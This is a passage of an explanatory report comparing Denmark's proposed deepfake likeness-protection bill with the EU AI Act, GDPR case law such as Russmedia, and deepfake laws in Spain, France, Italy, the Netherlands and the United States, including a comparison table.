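Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires deepfakes to be disclosed and AI output to be marked in machine-readable form, is scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2025, the Commission proposed amending the act to allow more time only for the machine-readable marks, and only for systems already on the market. The final deadline for those systems is unconfirmed. The Commission consulted on guidelines for Article 50 from 8 May to 3 June 2026, and respondents included the games publishers' association Video Games Europe (2026).

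The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes protects viewers. It applies whether or not the person shown has agreed, and a properly labelled deepfake satisfies it however humiliating it is. People who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity are exempt, so the stranger who posted the schoolteacher's video may not have had to label it. If a political party had made the video, it would have had to label it under the AI Act and get the teacher's consent under section 73a. The AI Act's preamble states that complying with the transparency rules does not make the content lawful.

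**The ban on "nudification" apps.** Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that undress people in pictures, the Commission announced that month. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, the European Parliament's negotiating position applied the ban to systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without consent, but exempted those with effective safety measures.

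This ban applies at an earlier stage than the Danish bill, to the kind of tool that Watson found online. But it does not remove pictures already posted, and it does not cover cloned voices or invented political speeches. It also depends on authorities finding the companies behind the apps, some of which operate outside the EU.

**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest existing substitute for section 73a. It covers a fake that identifies a living person, even if the fake is labelled or unrealistic and misleads nobody. Anyone who posts the fake to an unlimited audience cannot rely on the exemption for purely personal activities. The person shown can demand erasure, complain to the Danish Data Protection Agency for free, and claim compensation for distress even if they lost no money.

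The EU Court of Justice strengthened this route in December 2025 in *Russmedia*. An unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The company that ran the marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the company shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement. It also held that the company should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked, before publishing them, whether the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The liability exemption for hosting services did not protect the company against GDPR claims.

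Sensitive data include information about a person's sex life and political opinions, and the court did not accept that false information falls outside the category. The schoolteacher could therefore argue that a video of her recommending a political party contains sensitive data. If the judgment applied fully to social media, she would have a stronger claim against the platform than under section 73a, because the platform would have had to check the video before it appeared.

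It is very uncertain whether *Russmedia* applies to large social networks. The court relied partly on the marketplace's own role, including terms of use that let it exploit the advertisements commercially. Large social networks have similar terms but publish far more material, and they will argue that nobody can check it all in advance. Until the court decides a case about such a network, moderators are unlikely to treat *Russmedia* as settling the matter.

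Denmark also applies the GDPR for only ten years after a person's death, whereas the bill's protection would last 50 years. Section 73a would mainly give the teacher a shorter argument in a case she might often win without it.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not apply to Denmark because of the country's opt-out from EU justice policy, so section 264 e of the Danish Criminal Code matters more.

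The Danish debate has since moved from the people who post such material to the companies that distribute it. *Denmark Questions Platform Liability* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Folketing's Justice Committee held an open hearing with the justice minister, Nicolai Wammen, on 13 November 2026. Members wanted to know what the government could do, in Denmark and internationally, to pursue criminal cases against companies that distribute sexualised deepfakes of children. Section 73a carries no penalty, so it would not provide a basis for such cases.

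A conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The bill is most useful where these other rules are weakest, which is when a private person shares a realistic but non-sexual imitation without a commercial purpose.

### How other countries have drawn the line

France and Italy rely on criminal law. In France, it is an offence to share AI-generated images or words of a person without consent unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. A label therefore helps the person who shares the content, much as under the Danish draft. But a label is no defence to France's separate offence for sexual deepfakes. Italy's 2025 law makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause someone unjust harm by sharing deceptive AI content without consent.

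The Dutch proposal is the closest European equivalent to the Danish bill. It would also create a neighbouring right against deepfakes of a person, but Hugenholtz noted that it treats licensing far more favourably. ICTRecht pointed out that the Commission's reservations about the Danish bill also apply to the Dutch proposal. The proposal's progress is unconfirmed.

Spain's government has taken the approach that critics of the Danish bill prefer, which is to regulate AI replicas through the law on honour, privacy and image. In January 2026, it approved a draft to replace the 1982 act on those rights. Under the draft, using an AI-generated image or voice of someone without their permission, for example in advertising, would violate that person's rights. People could consent to the use of their image from the age of 16, and posting a photograph on social media would not give others permission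 to reuse it. Satire and fiction about public figures would remain lawful if the AI content is clearly labelled.

Under the Danish bill, a label may exempt any imitation from the ban, but under the Spanish draft it protects only certain works about public figures. A label would therefore not have excused the picture of Watson under the Spanish rules.

Spain's 1982 act also settles two questions that the Danish drafts leave open. First, a person may revoke consent at any time but must compensate the other party for the loss, including justified expectations. Under this rule, the woman who recorded the railway announcements could stop the advertisements but would have to pay compensation. Second, the act lists who can sue after a person's death, starting with anyone named for this in the will, then close relatives. The Folketing could adopt both rules and still keep the protection in copyright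 law.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes a person's name, image and voice property, which the owner can sell outright and leave to heirs. The IPKat mentioned it as one of the few statutes outside Europe on this subject. The act also lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract, and it covers software whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. The Danish bill does not cover such software, and its withdrawal rule in section 73a makes an outright sale of rights to a face almost pointless.

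The US federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since May 2025, covers only intimate images. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove reported images and must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The NO FAKES bill, also federal, would create a general right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee was due to vote on it on 18 June 2026, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), which put the maximum liability for platforms at $750,000 per work. The result of that vote is unconfirmed, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

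The table compares these models with the Danish one, using the notified draft for Denmark and the 2025 text for NO FAKES.

| | Denmark, section 73a | Spain, 2026 draft | Tennessee, ELVIS Act | US, NO FAKES | US, TAKE IT DOWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill tabled in October 2026 | Government draft; later steps unconfirmed | In force since July 2024 | Bill; passage unconfirmed | In force |
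| Who is protected | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | People shown in intimate images |
| Forbidden act | Sharing a realistic imitation | Unauthorised use of image or voice, including AI imitations | Unauthorised use in advertising or knowing publication; some tools | Sharing a highly realistic replica; some tools | Publishing real or AI-made intimate images |
| Consent | Specific; can be withdrawn | From age 16 | Licence or sale | Written licence, at most ten years for adults | Needed for publication |
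| After death | 50 years | Relatives can act | Ten years, longer if in commercial use | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | No separate term |
| Main exceptions | Satire and criticism, with limits; news | Labelled satire and fiction about public figures | News, criticism, satire and other protected speech | News, documentary, criticism, satire | Medical, legal and similar uses |
| Remedy | Removal; ordinary damages | Court orders and damages | Court orders, damages and profits; criminal penalty | Court orders and damages; removal by platforms | Removal in 48 hours; prison |

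The American NO FAKES bill is the most useful comparison, because its drafters also wanted a right for everyone but worried more about bad contracts. Under its ten-year limit, the actor who signed for life at 19 would be free at 29, whether the company had used her replica in an advertisement or a film. She could get out earlier under section 73a of the Danish bill, but might never be able to under section 65a.

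The games industry has also raised concerns about such rights in response to the US NO FAKES Act. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents American games companies, told the Senate committee that the bill's definition of a digital replica is too broad and does not distinguish harmful deepfakes from legitimate characters, according to PocketGamer.biz's *ESA warns No Fakes Act could create legal uncertainty*. In *The NO FAKES Act and the Video Game Industry*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warned that the bill could cover photorealistic athletes, the thousands of background characters in an open-world game, and the tools for making them.

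Much of this objection would not apply to the Danish text, which restricts neither making an imitation nor offering a tool. An invented background character imitates nobody, though if it happens to look like a real person, the studio faces the same uncertainty as the agency with the invented nurse. The objection is stronger for lifelike athletes. A studio that sold a football game in Denmark with lifelike versions of real players would need consent from each of them, and could not obtain it through a collective licence. The section also has no exception for fiction. Large studios usually have contracts for this already, but a small one making a game about a historical event may not.

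Outside Europe and the United States, governments have mostly regulated the technology or its most harmful uses. The IP Helpdesk noted that China requires providers to label synthetic content, while South Korea has focused on sexual deepfakes and deepfakes in elections. Japan has begun examining civil liability for the unauthorised use of a person's likeness or voice, which could eventually bring its law closer to Denmark's bill.

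### The prospect of an EU-wide rule

Denmark raised its idea at EU level before it had a bill. It chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the second half of 2025, and at the start of that term it asked the other member states whether the EU needed similar protection for artists and performers, according to *Denmark seeks views on bill to protect individuals from digital reproductions* (Preiss, 2025). The question concerned only performers, who were the easier case because they already have harmonised rights and even Hugenholtz thinks they need more.

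The clearest sign of support came from Ireland. According to the Istanbul Bar Association, the Danish culture minister said in early 2026 that Ireland had announced its intention to follow the Danish rules. This is weak evidence because it is one government's account of another's plans, and no Irish bill is confirmed. Ireland would be Denmark's most valuable ally because it is the platforms' home country. If Irish law contained the same ban, the platforms could no longer argue that Denmark was holding them to a stricter standard.

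The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, with the German conservative Axel Voss as rapporteur. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission welcomed the resolution in its formal reply, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2026). It had meanwhile opened a review of the 2019 copyright directive with a call for evidence on 13 May. The European Pirate Party's *Consultation Feedback* (2026) gives the reference for that call.

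That review gives Denmark a chance to raise performers' rights, but no proposal on digital replicas has been confirmed. CCIA Europe, a technology companies' association, asked the Commission in *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) to preserve the current balance of copyright rules, so it would probably oppose widening Article 17.

In its criticism of Denmark, the Commission acknowledged that the Danish initiative might show a need to consider a new EU-wide category of illegal content, according to ICTRecht. Such a category would avoid the dispute about copyright, since the EU could forbid certain imitations without giving anyone a right to license them. One report of an imitation would also be enough for all 27 EU countries.

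Member states would find it hard to agree on the exceptions to an EU rule, because they differ on what counts as satire and how much a politician must tolerate. Denmark has had trouble settling these questions even for itself. An EU rule limited to sexual deepfakes or cloned performances would be much easier to pass than a general right for everyone.

In the sponsored article *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, Olson (2026), a partner at the firm Zacco, expects the Danish rules to have effects beyond the country's borders and perhaps serve as a model for others. Platforms might extend a reporting form built for Danes to other users, and other parliaments might copy the bill's text. But lawmakers elsewhere will want to see whether section 73a gets videos removed faster than the GDPR and criminal law already do, and no country can yet provide figures on this.
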